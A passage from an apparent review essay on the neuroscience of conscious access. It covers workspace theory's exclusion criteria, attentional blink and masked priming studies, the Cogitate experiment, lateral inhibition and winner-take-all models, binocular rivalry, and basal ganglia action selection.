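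The two states also appeared when nobody had to report the sounds. At random moments in this session, the researchers asked participants what was on their mind. Participants answered "the sound" 19 per cent of the time, and the late activity predicted when they would give this answer. Activity in a frontal area involved in preparing movements disappeared, and so did the P300, a large positive wave that workspace theorists had proposed as a mark of conscious access. Sergent and colleagues conclude that the P300 reflects decisions about the stimulus. They suggest that, without a task, contents enter a "global playground", a broad network that shares and maintains them for no particular purpose.

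This makes it less likely that reporting creates the two states. But the recordings came from scalp electrodes, which locate activity poorly, and Sergent and colleagues acknowledge that the late activity recorded without a task might be confined to the temporal lobes. If so, it would be a local switch that happens to predict what people notice. Telling these possibilities apart would require testing what other processes can do with the sound.

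### When two tasks collide

When a second target arrives soon after the first and no later image masks it, people usually still respond to it correctly but late, a delay known as the psychological refractory period. Mariano Sigman and Dehaene studied this delay in 2008 by asking people to use their right hand to compare a number and their left to judge the pitch of a tone. The tone came 0, 300, 900 or 1,200 milliseconds after the number. The early brain response to the tone always followed it by the same interval, but when the two stimuli came together, the late positive response to the tone was delayed until the number task had progressed. Responses to the number were unaffected.

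People do not notice this delay. In later experiments that Dehaene describes, participants estimated how long they had spent on each task, and their estimates for the second task stayed constant even when their true response time had grown greatly. When the first stimulus was a sound and the second a letter, they thought the letter had appeared just as they finished the sound task or afterward, although it had appeared earlier.

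These results bear on the single-outcome criterion because they involve two consumers, one for choosing which key to press and one for judging when the letter appeared. Both seem to depend on the same late event. If each had its own access to the letter, people could press the key late and still know that the letter had appeared earlier. The evidence concerns when a content enters, but the criterion also concerns which content enters. The balancing test would need two equally strong words and several different responses on each trial, and none of the experiments described here had both. In the vowel study, listeners gave two responses per trial, but both were about the same sound.

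### What people can still do with what they missed

In 2006 Dehaene and four colleagues divided unconscious contents into two main categories. On this view, conscious access requires both a strong enough stimulus and attention (Dehaene 2026, *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*). A *subliminal* stimulus is too weak or too brief to reach awareness even if a person attends to it. A *preconscious* stimulus is strong enough, but the person's attention is elsewhere. It can cause intense activity in sensory and motor processors and influence later responses at several levels, but the person cannot report it for the time being.

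A word missed during the attentional blink is preconscious, which makes it the clearest example of a candidate that lost to other content. A word flashed between two masks is subliminal and might have gone unseen even without a rival. Both cases matter to the exclusion criterion.

In 1996, Steven Luck, Edward Vogel and Kimron Shapiro tested whether the brain still processes the meaning of a word that people miss during the attentional blink. Participants read a context word at the start of each trial and then watched a rapid stream containing two targets. The second target was a word either related or unrelated to the context word. An unrelated word normally produces a larger N400, a negative brain wave about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. During the blink, people became much worse at reporting whether the second word was related, but the difference in the N400 was as large as it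 was outside the blink. Their brains had therefore identified the word and compared its meaning with that of a word read several seconds earlier.

This violates the exclusion criterion as literally stated, because some language process took the losing word as input and its output depended on which word it was. One could avoid this conclusion by leaving that process off the list of consumers, on the grounds that it works before the contest, but then the list would exclude any process that a losing content reaches.

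Subliminal stimuli can influence movement. In an experiment published in 1998, Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues asked people to press one key if a number was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. Before each target number, a different number, the prime, appeared for 43 milliseconds, hidden between strings of random letters. Participants could not say what the prime was, but they responded about 24 milliseconds faster when it corresponded to the same key as the target. Brain recordings showed that the prime had begun to activate the motor cortex for the response it indicated. The participants' brains had therefore recognized the unseen number, compared it with 5 and begun to prepare a movement.

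The keys had no connection with numbers before the experiment, so the instructions must have set up this sequence. The participants had consciously prepared a link between numbers and keys, and a stimulus they did not see could then activate it. Naccache and others later found that such priming also depends on attention. The effect on behaviour is real but narrow, shifting the speed of one prepared response by a few hundredths of a second.

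Unseen contents can also last surprisingly long. In 2016 Jean-Rémi King, Niccolo Pescetelli and Dehaene asked people to briefly remember the angle of a masked pattern of stripes while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic fields. The researchers could decode the angle during the delay even on trials in which people reported seeing nothing, and the network that maintained it extended into parietal and frontal areas. According to Mashour and colleagues, the activity that follows an unseen stimulus can go on for a second or more, but as a slowly decaying wave without sudden ignition. Decoding a content from the frontal cortex is therefore poor evidence of global access, since the content may be there even when the person can neither describe it nor say that anything appeared.

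Some stimuli that lose at first win later. In 2013 Sergent and colleagues flashed a striped pattern for 50 milliseconds, faint enough that people perceived its orientation about 80 per cent of the time. A brief cue then drew attention to where the pattern had been or to another place. A cue at the right place improved judgements of the pattern's orientation, ratings of its visibility, and people's ability to tell a pattern from an empty screen, even though the pattern had already gone. This last improvement suggests that the cue did more than make people readier to report a pattern. Researchers have since repeated the finding, including with sounds, and Mashour and colleagues report that a cue can work as late as 900 milliseconds after the stimulus.

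The missed pattern must have persisted in some form, or the cue would have had nothing to bring into awareness. Exclusion in humans is therefore temporary and in this case can end within a second. A delayed question about a missed stimulus may create access to it in the same way.

The word "preconscious" is disputed. Victor Lamme, Ned Block and others suggest that people experience preconscious contents but cannot report them. If they are right, that changes what we can conclude from the experiments about experience, but the losing content is still unavailable for report, and the exclusion criterion requires only that.

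### The Cogitate experiment

All of these studies compare winning contents with losing ones, but the largest recent test of workspace theory included only winning ones. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results of this test, which was run by the Cogitate consortium. The consortium brought together supporters of the two theories and researchers committed to neither, and they agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure. The rival theory, integrated information theory, identifies consciousness with the way a network acts on itself and places it mainly at the back of the cortex.

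The 256 participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. They watched for a few specified targets, so most of what they saw required no response. Of the participants, 120 were scanned with functional MRI, 102 had the magnetic fields of their brains measured, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

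According to the workspace account, the prefrontal cortex should ignite briefly when an image appears and again when it disappears, because the blank screen is new content. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when the image appeared, but none of the 655 in the main analysis showed the predicted pair of responses. An exploratory analysis found one electrode that responded at both moments, but earlier than predicted. The same method found such pairs in the visual cortex, so it could detect them.

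A further problem was that the researchers found little or no prefrontal information about some details that participants saw clearly. Using the implanted electrodes, a decoder could tell faces from objects with about 70 per cent accuracy in the prefrontal cortex and over 95 per cent at the back of the brain, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But they found no prefrontal information about which particular face or object a person was looking at. They could read which way a face was turned from the back of the brain, but not from the prefrontal electrodes or functional MRI. Magnetic recordings gave about 35 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and even that small excess may have leaked from other areas.

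The evidence on communication between brain areas was mixed. The measure chosen in advance did not show the predicted synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the areas specialised for faces and objects, but a second, exploratory measure did, at the predicted time. Integrated information theory did no better overall, because the sustained synchrony it predicted at the back of the cortex did not appear.

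Workspace theorists replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. They stress that the experiment confirmed ignition after an image appeared, however long it stayed on screen and whether or not it mattered to the task. They add that the study could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because every image was clearly visible.

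The reply is right that an experiment without missed stimuli cannot show how winners differ from losers, so Cogitate provides almost no evidence about exclusion. But the reply is weaker on availability. If someone sees that a face is turned to the left and could report it at once, the face's direction should be available throughout the workspace. The prefrontal cortex is supposed to be a major part of that workspace, yet the recordings from it contained at best weak information about the direction.

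There are several possible explanations. The recordings may have been too coarse, since they did not pick up single neurons. The details could also be held in parietal, temporal and cingulate areas, which Mashour and colleagues had already argued may be as important as the prefrontal cortex. Or the direction of an irrelevant face may remain in the visual cortex until the person needs it. It would then be accessible without having been broadcast, which fits the difference between available and used contents but is hard to reconcile with a theory that equates conscious experience with the broadcast itself. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test of the two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from individual neurons more easily.

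### A weaker form of exclusion

Human conscious access does not meet the exclusion criterion as first stated. Losing contents can still be decoded, sometimes from frontal areas, and they can affect how people process meaning and how quickly they press a key. If a contest over global access required strict exclusion, the human brain, the theory's main example, would not qualify.

People seem to lose the ability to use the content in ways for which they have no prepared route. *Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior* describes the workspace account as holding that a person must become conscious of a stimulus before responding to it in a flexible, non-routine way. Changeux and Dehaene (2008), in *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, similarly report that people adjust their strategy only after trials they have consciously perceived. Later experiments found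 that unseen stimuli can slightly affect how people switch tasks and stop actions, but Dehaene considers these effects minuscule and attributes them to a brief prefrontal response that fails to ignite.

The weaker criterion is therefore that the losing content is no longer available for flexible and general use during the episode. Suppose someone misses the number 7. The 7 may still speed up her key press if the task is to press with the right hand for numbers above 5. But she should be unable to name the number, add 3 to it, compare it with a phone number and use the answer to decide what to do next. If she can do all of these, the 7 has not been excluded, however little of it a decoder finds.

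This version is harder to test than the strict one, which a single effect of the losing content could refute. Researchers who call every surviving effect "local" or "routine" after seeing the results could never find a violation. They have to choose the range of uses beforehand, include some that the system has not practised, and measure how well it performs each one with the winning content and with the losing content.

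## Lateral inhibition in the cortex

Most models of conscious access use inhibition to pick the winner, but the same mechanism also works in circuits that cannot support global access. One of the best understood is in the eye of the horseshoe crab, *Limulus*. Behind each facet sits a cluster of light-sensitive cells that sends impulses towards the brain along its own nerve fibre. In his Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, Hartline (1967) recalls that he first assumed these units were independent, but then noticed that stray light in the laboratory often lowered the firing rate of the unit he was recording. The light fell more directly on neighbouring units, which inhibited the recorded unit through a mesh of fibres running sideways behind the facets. Cutting those fibres abolished the effect.

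Hartline and Ratliff (1957), in *Inhibitory interaction of receptor units in the eye of Limulus*, recorded two units at once. Over 1.5 seconds, unit A fired 53 impulses when only A received light, and unit B fired 46 when only B did. With the same light on both, A fired 43 and B fired 35, so each had slowed the other. How much a unit slowed its neighbour depended on its own current firing rate, which the neighbour was slowing in turn. Below a threshold rate a unit had no effect on its neighbour, and above it the inhibition grew roughly in proportion. When both units fire above their thresholds, their steady rates are

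$$r_1 = e_1 - K_{12}\,(r_2 - r^0_{12}), \qquad r_2 = e_2 - K_{21}\,(r_1 - r^0_{21})$$

where $e_1$ is the rate at which unit 1 would fire without inhibition, $K_{12}$ is the strength of unit 2's effect on unit 1, and $r^0_{12}$ is the threshold of that effect.

To see what this does to a difference between the units, suppose that the thresholds are zero and both coefficients equal $K$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

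$$r_1 - r_2 = \frac{e_1 - e_2}{1-K}$$

With $K = 0.5$, inhibition lowers both rates but doubles the gap between them. The effect is strongest at edges, because close neighbours inhibit each other more than distant ones. A unit just inside the bright side of an edge has some neighbours in the dark, which inhibit it little, so it fires faster than units deeper in the bright area. When Ratliff and Hartline moved a pattern with a gradual change in brightness across the eye, the firing rate had a peak and a dip where people see a bright and a dark band in the same pattern.

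### From contrast to a single winner

In the crab's eye both units keep firing, and their fibres carry both signals towards the brain. Stronger inhibition can silence one of them. To follow this over time, let each rate move towards the value that its input and the current inhibition would produce:

$$\tau \frac{dr_1}{dt} = -r_1 + [e_1 - K r_2]_+, \qquad \tau \frac{dr_2}{dt} = -r_2 + [e_2 - K r_1]_+$$

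The brackets $[x]_+$ mean $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, since a firing rate can't be negative. The constant $\tau$ sets how fast the firing rate changes.

Let $e_1 = 51$ and $e_2 = 49$, which gives the first unit an advantage of about 4 per cent. If $\tau$ is 10 milliseconds, each rate moves a fifth of the way to its target in a step of 2 milliseconds. Both rates start at zero, so after one step they are 10.2 and 9.8. With $K = 2$, the first unit's next target is $51 - 2 \times 9.8 = 31.4$ and the second's is $49 - 2 \times 10.2 = 28.6$, which brings the rates to 14.4 and 13.6. The table continues this run and adds one with weaker inhibition.

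| Time (ms) | $K = 0.5$: unit 1, unit 2 | $K = 2$: unit 1, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.6, 26.9 | 18.0, 15.0 |
| 20 | 33.7, 31.1 | 21.9, 11.5 |
| 30 | 34.8, 31.6 | 30.8, 4.5 |
| 40 | 35.1, 31.5 | 40.7, 1.5 |
| 60 | 35.2, 31.4 | 49.1, 0.2 |
| 80 | 35.3, 31.4 | 50.7, 0.0 |

With the weaker inhibition, the gap grows from 2 to about 4 and stops. With the stronger, unit 1 ends up firing as if it had no rival. The difference lies in what happens to a lead $d = r_1 - r_2$ while both targets are positive:

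$$\tau \frac{dd}{dt} = (e_1 - e_2) + (K-1)\,d$$

If $K$ is below 1, the lead levels off, but if $K$ is above 1, the lead reinforces itself until the loser falls silent. With unequal coefficients, the condition for this winner-take-all behaviour is $K_{12}K_{21} > 1$. Weak inhibition can also silence a loser, but only one with a much weaker input. With $K = 0.5$, the loser's input has to be at most half the winner's. In Hartline and Ratliff's pair, ignoring the thresholds, the coefficients are about 0.29 and 0.26, so their product is less than 0.08.

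Above the critical strength, the outcome can also depend on which unit was active first. If unit 2 is already firing at 49 when unit 1's input of 51 arrives, unit 1's target is $51 - 98$, which is negative, so unit 1 stays silent despite its stronger input.

Lateral inhibition in the cortex depends on separate inhibitory cells, whereas in the crab a branch of the unit's own nerve fibre inhibits its neighbours. The cortical cells that send signals over long distances are almost all excitatory, and they suppress a competitor by exciting inhibitory cells near it. Roughly one cortical neuron in five is inhibitory, and most of these have short axons. Even competition between distant areas would therefore rely on local inhibitory cells for its last step, so finding that a circuit's inhibition is anatomically local doesn't rule out competition for global access.

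Suppose the two units are groups of cells in a visual area, one for left-tilted lines and one for right-tilted lines, and their only output goes to a circuit that steers the eyes. With $K = 2$, one group clearly wins within about 50 milliseconds. While the winner fires at 51, raising the loser's input from 49 to 60 changes nothing, because the loser stays silent. For the eye-movement circuit, exclusion therefore holds even in its strict form, and the single-outcome criterion holds trivially because there is only one consumer. Only availability fails, because the processes for speech and memory could use information about the tilt but don't receive it. Long axons from the winning cells to those processes could supply it without changing the inhibition. A recording of the two groups alone would look the same with or without those axons.

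### Binocular rivalry

When each eye sees a different image in the same place, such as stripes tilted left and stripes tilted right, people usually see one image for a short while and then the other, rather than a blend, even though neither image changes. This alternation, called binocular rivalry, looks like a contest for awareness because the person can describe and remember the dominant image but not the suppressed one.

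The two-unit circuit produces such alternations without the rest of the brain if its units also fatigue. Let both inputs be 50 and $K = 2$. The dominant unit starts at 50 and keeps the other at zero. As the dominant unit fatigues, its rate falls, and once it drops below 25, its inhibition no longer cancels the other unit's input. The other unit then begins to fire, becomes dominant and eventually fatigues too.

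For a long time, most researchers thought binocular rivalry was a contest between cells that respond to only one eye. Kovács, Papathomas and colleagues (1996) challenged this view in *When the brain changes its mind* by cutting two pictures into patches and mixing them, so that each eye received parts of both. People still saw whole pictures some of the time, which a contest between the eyes can't explain by itself. In *The face inversion effect in opponent-stimulus rivalry*, the images flickered and switched eyes, yet the same image could remain dominant after the switch. Most researchers now think that rivalry involves several levels of the visual system, and that how much each level contributes depends on the images.

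Rivalry also comes close to the balancing test for a single outcome, because the two images can be about equally strong and there is more than one readout. When the images move in opposite directions, the eyes involuntarily follow the dominant one. According to *The No-Report Paradigm*, Frässle and colleagues confirmed that these movements match what people report. *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?* reports that the pupil also narrows when the brighter image becomes dominant. If eye movements, pupil size and speech each depended on a separate contest, they should often disagree. Their agreement suggests a common source, but that source could be a contest in visual cortex whose result passes to everything downstream.

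Dominance is also sometimes incomplete. During a transition people often see a patchwork of both images, as *Binocular rivalry under naturalistic geometry* points out, which suggests separate contests in different parts of the visual field. This is consistent with the single-outcome criterion as long as every consumer receives the same patchwork. A person would violate the criterion if her hand responded to the left-tilted stripes in one spot while she described right-tilted stripes there.

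### Rivalry without awareness

In 2016 Zou, He and Zhang asked whether rivalry requires awareness of the competing patterns. They showed people coloured stripes that swapped colours in a 30-hertz flicker, so fast that people saw only a uniform field. The invisible stripes still competed when their orientations differed between the two eyes. The researchers inferred this from brief test stimuli shown to one eye, because people could not report switches between patterns they could not see. They concluded that the competition probably takes place in sensory cortex, with little involvement of higher areas.

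This is the closest human case to the pair of cell groups with no connection to speech, because people could not name the dominant orientation. The measurements show suppression between the eyes, but they don't establish that one pattern fully suppressed the other. They also don't show that visible patterns compete in the same way, because visible patterns activate later areas that could contribute to the competition.

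Brain imaging of visible rivalry had pointed to such areas. Researchers compared real switches with replayed ones, in which a film imitates the same sequence of percepts. The two look alike to the observer, but only real switches need a cause inside the brain. *Feedback information transfer in the human brain reflects bistable perception* reviews several of these studies, which found stronger activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex during real switches. Some researchers took this as a sign that the prefrontal cortex triggers the switches. When Frässle and colleagues tracked percepts through eye movements instead of asking for reports, much of the frontal difference disappeared.

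Leaving out the report may not be enough, because people with nothing to do may still notice each switch and think about it. Block calls this the "bored monkey" problem. As *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* explains, he wants experiments that remove the thinking as well, and he believes that one already exists. Brascamp, Blake and Knapen (2015), in *Negligible fronto-parietal BOLD activity accompanying unreportable switches in bistable perception*, gave each eye its own field of jittering dots. The fields were so similar that observers could not tell when dominance passed from one eye to the other. The frontal and parietal responses became negligible when switches were unnoticeable in this way. Brascamp and colleagues infer that such responses result from switches rather than cause them, and that the brain can select between percepts without its executive areas.

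A workspace theorist can accept most of that, since sensory circuits may determine when a switch happens while the prefrontal cortex is still needed for awareness of the winning stimulus. The experiment also provides little evidence about how the prefrontal cortex represents what a person sees. The dots changed direction every 300 milliseconds whichever eye was dominant, so a switch changed what the observer saw no more than these regular changes did. Any frontal response to each new direction would have continued throughout, without rising at the switches.

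In 2022, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether activity in the prefrontal cortex reflects the content of perception. They showed macaques opposite motions, one to each eye, and recorded many prefrontal neurons at once. The monkeys didn't have to report what they saw, so the researchers used their eye movements to tell which motion was dominant. They could decode the dominant direction from the prefrontal activity as it changed. Functional MRI can miss such a pattern because it averages over many neurons. Workspace theorists see the result as evidence that the winning percept reaches the prefrontal cortex even without a report. Their opponents can reply with Block's objection that the monkeys may still have been thinking about the motion. Decoding also doesn't show that any process used the information about direction, or that the competition took place in the prefrontal cortex. The direction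 would also be decodable there if the competition were resolved in visual cortex and the result then sent forward.

Stimulation is better evidence of a causal role. *Parietal theta burst TMS does not modulate bistable perception* found no effect of magnetic stimulation of the parietal cortex, but it cites two experiments in which stimulating the prefrontal cortex did affect switching. In one, the alternations became less frequent. The prefrontal cortex therefore probably influences rivalry, but it could change the rate of switching even if the competition happens elsewhere. In the two-unit circuit, a weak outside input to the dominant unit would delay the next switch, but inhibition within the circuit would still determine which unit dominates.

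### One global contest made of local ones

In the models Maia and Cleeremans review, competing units inhibit each other within each layer, and excitatory connections run in both directions between layers. The local contests constrain one another until the whole network settles into a stable interpretation of its input. Maia and Cleeremans would therefore reject the choice between locating competition in visual cortex and locating it in a separate workspace. On their account, the prefrontal cortex is special because it can keep a representation active without input, and so bias contests elsewhere for as long as a task lasts. This bias doesn't guarantee the result, since a striking stimulus can win without it.

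Two linked areas are enough to show how this could work. Each has one unit for content $a$ and one for content $b$, which inhibit each other with strength $K$. Each unit also excites the unit for the same content in the other area with strength $J$. If $d$ and $d'$ are the leads of $a$ over $b$ in the two areas, and both areas receive the same inputs, then while all four units are active

$$\tau\frac{dd}{dt} = (e_a - e_b) + (K-1)\,d + J\,d'$$

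and the equation for $d'$ is the same with $d$ and $d'$ exchanged. Adding the two equations shows that a lead shared by both areas feeds its own growth if $K + J > 1$. Subtracting them shows that a disagreement between the areas dies out if $K - J < 1$.

Take $K = 0.5$ and $J = 0.6$. The earlier run with $K = 0.5$ showed that neither area could produce a clear winner alone, but when the areas are linked, the same unit wins in both. With inputs of 51 and 49, $a$ ends up firing at $51/(1-0.6) = 127.5$ in both areas, and $b$ is silent. Driving $b$ hard enough in one area then makes the other area switch as well. A test for separate contests that drives only one area would therefore classify this system as having a single contest, even though it has no workspace and all of its inhibition is local.

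Some evidence favours such links. Maia and Cleeremans mention the McGurk effect, in which the sight of a speaker's lips changes the syllable a listener hears. They also cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of a motion area made people see movement, but not if a second pulse disrupted the primary visual cortex shortly afterwards. The motion area apparently needed the primary visual cortex to produce the percept. For rivalry, *Feedback information transfer in the human brain reflects bistable perception* reports that signals from higher to lower areas reflect the current percept even when people do not have to report it. Maia and Cleeremans add that people usually see one image or the other, as expected if the local contests settle together. The patchwork seen during transitions would then appear before the contests have all settled on the same image.

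This view is hard to distinguish from a workspace contest, and Maia and Cleeremans acknowledge that the two may differ only in emphasis, because Dehaene's workspace neurons are spread over many areas. One way to tell them apart is to test whether unrelated contents compete. Left and right tilt conflict within a visual circuit, but a tilted line and a spoken word do not. These two should still interfere with each other in a workspace with inhibition like that in Connor and Shanahan's model, which responds to total activity regardless of its pattern. The delay people show when a number and a tone arrive together suggests such interference, but it could also come from a circuit for choosing responses that both tasks share.

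An experimenter could test this more directly by making the supposed workspace neurons carry right tilt after the visual contest had settled on left tilt. If speech, memory and deliberate action then reflected right tilt while the visual areas still represented left tilt, the workspace would have an outcome of its own. If speech, memory and action changed only when the visual areas also changed, linked local contests would be the better explanation. The measurement would have to be quick, because workspace neurons also send signals back to the visual areas and could soon switch them too. None of the rivalry experiments described here changes what the supposed workspace neurons represent in this way. Magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex has changed how often perception switches, but this does not show whether the prefrontal cortex can hold one image while the visual cortex holds the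 other.

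## Action selection in the basal ganglia

An animal can't run towards food and away from a predator at the same time, so its nervous system has to select one action. Many neuroscientists think that the basal ganglia, a group of connected nuclei deep in the brain, do much of this selection. If they are right, a single outcome may be weak evidence of global access, because the basal ganglia could select an action for the whole body without that selection ever becoming available for speech or reasoning.

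Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, argue for a central selector partly because it needs fewer connections. If $n$ competitors all inhibit one another directly, like the units in the models of visual cortex, they need $n(n-1)$ connections. If each has one connection to a central selector and one back, they need $2n$. For 100 competitors, direct inhibition takes 9,900 connections and a central selector takes 200. Adding one more competitor takes 200 new connections in the first case and 2 in the second. The difference matters most when the competing systems lie far apart. Redgrave and colleagues also expect selection to occur throughout the brain, much of it in local circuits with no separate selector.

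### How the basal ganglia release an action

Humphries and Gurney write in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* that the output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly, at about 60 spikes per second in primates. This firing inhibits circuits in the thalamus and brainstem. *Mechanisms for selection of basic motor programs* (2005) lists walking, chewing, swallowing and eye movements among the motor programs under this constant inhibition. To select an action, the basal ganglia stop inhibiting its circuit.

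Signals from the cortex reach the output cells by two main routes. In the direct pathway, cells in the striatum, the largest input nucleus, inhibit the output cells for one particular action, which releases that action. The other route runs through the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output cells for all the actions and so strengthens their inhibition of each one. Mink, developing his 1996 hypothesis in *The Basal Ganglia and Involuntary Movements*, describes the combined result as helping the desired movement while inhibiting others that would interfere with it. When this arrangement breaks down, people may make unintended movements.

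*A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I* (2001), by Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, gives each possible action a channel through these nuclei and a single number, its salience, which measures how strongly the current situation favours it. A much simplified version for three actions is

$$o_i = \Big[\,60 + \sum_j s_j - 3s_i\,\Big]_+$$

where $s_i$ is the salience of action $i$ and $o_i$ is the firing rate of its output cells. The 60 is their resting rate, the sum is the excitation from the subthalamic nucleus, and $3s_i$ is the inhibition from the direct pathway. The weights of 1 and 3 keep the arithmetic easy. An action is free to proceed when its output cells fall silent.

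Suppose that feeding has a salience of 50, drinking 25 and escape 15. The saliences add up to 90, so the output rate for feeding is $60 + 90 - 150 = 0$. The rates for drinking and escape are 75 and 105, so both actions are inhibited more strongly than at rest. Then a threat raises the salience of escape to 80.

| Saliences (feeding, drinking, escape) | Output rates | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 25, 15 | 0, 75, 105 | feeding |
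| 50, 25, 80, subthalamic route only | 65, 140, 170 | none |
| 50, 25, 80, both routes | 65, 140, 0 | escape |
| 50, 50, 15 | 25, 25, 130 | none |
| 80, 80, 5 | 0, 0, 210 | feeding and drinking |

The second row shows the first moments after the threat appears. The subthalamic route is faster than the direct pathway, so the extra excitation arrives before the direct pathway has responded to the new salience of escape. Feeding stops although the animal is as hungry as before, and for a moment no other action replaces it. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that this pause makes it easier to impose a new action.

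In the last two rows, two actions are equally salient and the formula fails to pick one. It releases neither when both saliences are moderate, and both when they are high. The full models have further mechanisms that make ties rarer. For instance, a released channel can excite its own input through a loop from the thalamus to the cortex and back, so a small lead grows, much as it does between two units that strongly inhibit each other. Even so, *A robot model of the basal ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2006) reports that when such a model controlled a small foraging robot, the robot's behaviour partly disintegrated when several actions were highly salient at once. The paper compares this to the behaviour of animals in conflict. A central selector therefore does not guarantee a single outcome, and it is most likely to fail in the balanced conditions used to test for a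 single outcome.

Many weak competitors cause a different problem. If three more actions with a salience of 20 each join the first row of the table, the subthalamic excitation rises from 90 to 150, and the output rate for feeding rises from 0 to 60. Feeding would then stop because of competitors that could not win themselves. The 2001 model avoids this with a feedback loop in which the subthalamic nucleus excites part of the globus pallidus, which in turn inhibits the subthalamic nucleus. If the loop halved the excitation from 150 to 75, the basal ganglia would release feeding again.

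Some of the best evidence that this brake controls behaviour comes from experiments that remove it. Redgrave and colleagues describe rats given a drug that silenced the output cells that normally restrain the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that turns the head and eyes towards a stimulus. The rats seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and biting it if they could. They did not get used to repeated touches.

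This is an intervention on the supposed shared variable, but it shows control over only one kind of action. Humphries and Gurney also note that damage to the basal ganglia does not prevent movement, so other circuits must be able to start movements. The roles of the direct and indirect pathways are disputed too. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* reports that in mice choosing between two actions, the direct pathway affected the choice linearly. The indirect pathway, which runs from the striatum through the globus pallidus, could push the choice in either direction, depending on its inputs and the state of the network. In monkeys the two pathways overlap considerably, but Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020), in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, found that a model with this overlap still selected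 actions.

### Hidden arrows that slow the matching response

People usually know what they are doing, so everyday behaviour doesn't show whether selecting an action requires awareness. Experimenters therefore hide one of the signals that could influence the action. Masked numbers can speed up a prepared key press, but a masked stimulus can also slow the response associated with it.

In Eimer and Schlaghecken's *Effects of masked stimuli on motor activation* (1998), people pressed a left or right key according to the direction of a visible arrow. Another arrow, the prime, appeared first for 16 milliseconds and was then hidden by a mask. People could identify the prime no better than by guessing. Surprisingly, they responded more slowly when it pointed the same way as the visible arrow. Recordings over the motor cortex suggested that the brain first began to prepare the response that matched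 the prime, but that about 300 milliseconds after the prime appeared, preparation shifted towards the other hand, which could explain the slower responses.

In *Facilitatory and inhibitory effects of masked prime stimuli on motor activation*, Eimer (1999) repeated the experiment with 12 people. They took 433 milliseconds on average to respond when the prime and target arrows matched, 405 after a neutral prime and 396 when the arrows pointed in opposite directions. The times were almost the same (437, 412 and 401 milliseconds) when the visible target was a plus sign to the left or right of the screen's centre, which suggests that the effect didn't come from seeing the same shape twice, which can make the second one harder to perceive. When less time passed between prime and response, a matching prime made people faster. Eimer concludes that the prime activates a response directly and that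 a central mechanism then suppresses it, so that irrelevant information doesn't control behaviour.

The mask could also explain the reversal without inhibition. It consisted of a left-pointing and a right-pointing arrow laid over each other, so after a left-pointing prime, the only new element was the right-pointing arrow, which could itself have primed the right hand. In a review of unconscious cognitive control, van Gaal and colleagues accept that such stimulus features may explain part of the effect. Kiesel, Berner and Kunde note that researchers have replicated the reversal many times, but in special settings.

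One of the 1998 experiments is harder to explain this way, because it involved only one response. People had to press a key when they saw the go stimulus and do nothing when they saw the no-go stimulus. They wrongly pressed the key on 10.6 per cent of no-go trials after a hidden no-go stimulus, but on only 3.3 per cent after a hidden go stimulus. One would expect this if the hidden go stimulus had activated the response and the brain had then suppressed it.

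These scalp recordings could not show whether the basal ganglia were involved. In 2003, Adam Aron and colleagues found more direct evidence by linking the reversed effect to activity in the thalamus and the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. They also found that the effect was abnormal in people with Huntington's disease, which damages the striatum.

### Unseen signals to stop

Stopping an action on instruction looks like deliberate control, and many researchers thought it required awareness. In a 2008 experiment, Simon van Gaal and others asked people to press a button when they saw a black ring, but not if a grey circle came just before it. On some trials the circle appeared only 17 milliseconds before the ring, and the ring hid it. People still withheld their response slightly more often on these trials than on trials with no circle. When they were later asked whether a circle had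 appeared, they were right 51 per cent of the time.

Van Gaal, Lamme and colleagues, in *Dissociable Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Conscious and Unconscious Control of Behavior*, then studied a harder case, in which people had to cancel a response already under way. An arrow showed which key to press, followed on some trials by the word STOP and on others by a neutral word that meant they should go on. When STOP was visible, people cancelled about 54 per cent of their responses. When strings of consonants hid the words, people did not cancel significantly more responses after STOP than after the neutral word ($p = 0.16$). In an earlier experiment of theirs, reviewed in *Consciousness and cognitive control*, an invisible stop signal did sometimes stop a response completely. Complete stopping by unseen signals is therefore rare at best.

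The hidden word slowed people down. In the second session, the slower half of their responses took about 26 milliseconds longer after a hidden STOP than after a hidden neutral word, while the faster half hardly differed. The time it takes to stop explains this pattern. A visible STOP appeared about 180 milliseconds after the arrow and took about 300 milliseconds to work, so it could prevent only responses slower than roughly half a second. The hidden word also mainly affected late responses, as expected if it started the same process more weakly.

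Whether people truly failed to see the word is less certain. Of 19 participants, 4 could tell the hidden STOP from the neutral word better than by chance, so van Gaal and colleagues excluded them. The other 15 were right 52.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Each took 192 trials, and a single person would have needed about 57 per cent to count as better than chance. As a group, however, they were about 3.6 standard errors above 50 per cent:

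$$\frac{52.4 - 50}{2.6/\sqrt{15}} \approx 3.6$$

Some participants had probably picked up a little information about the word, but they may not have seen it. People can guess correctly without any impression of a stimulus, and these participants never detected the hidden word when asked directly whether STOP had appeared. In the 2008 experiment, people who were better at detecting the hidden circle withheld fewer responses because of it. If occasional glimpses had caused the effect, these people should have withheld more.

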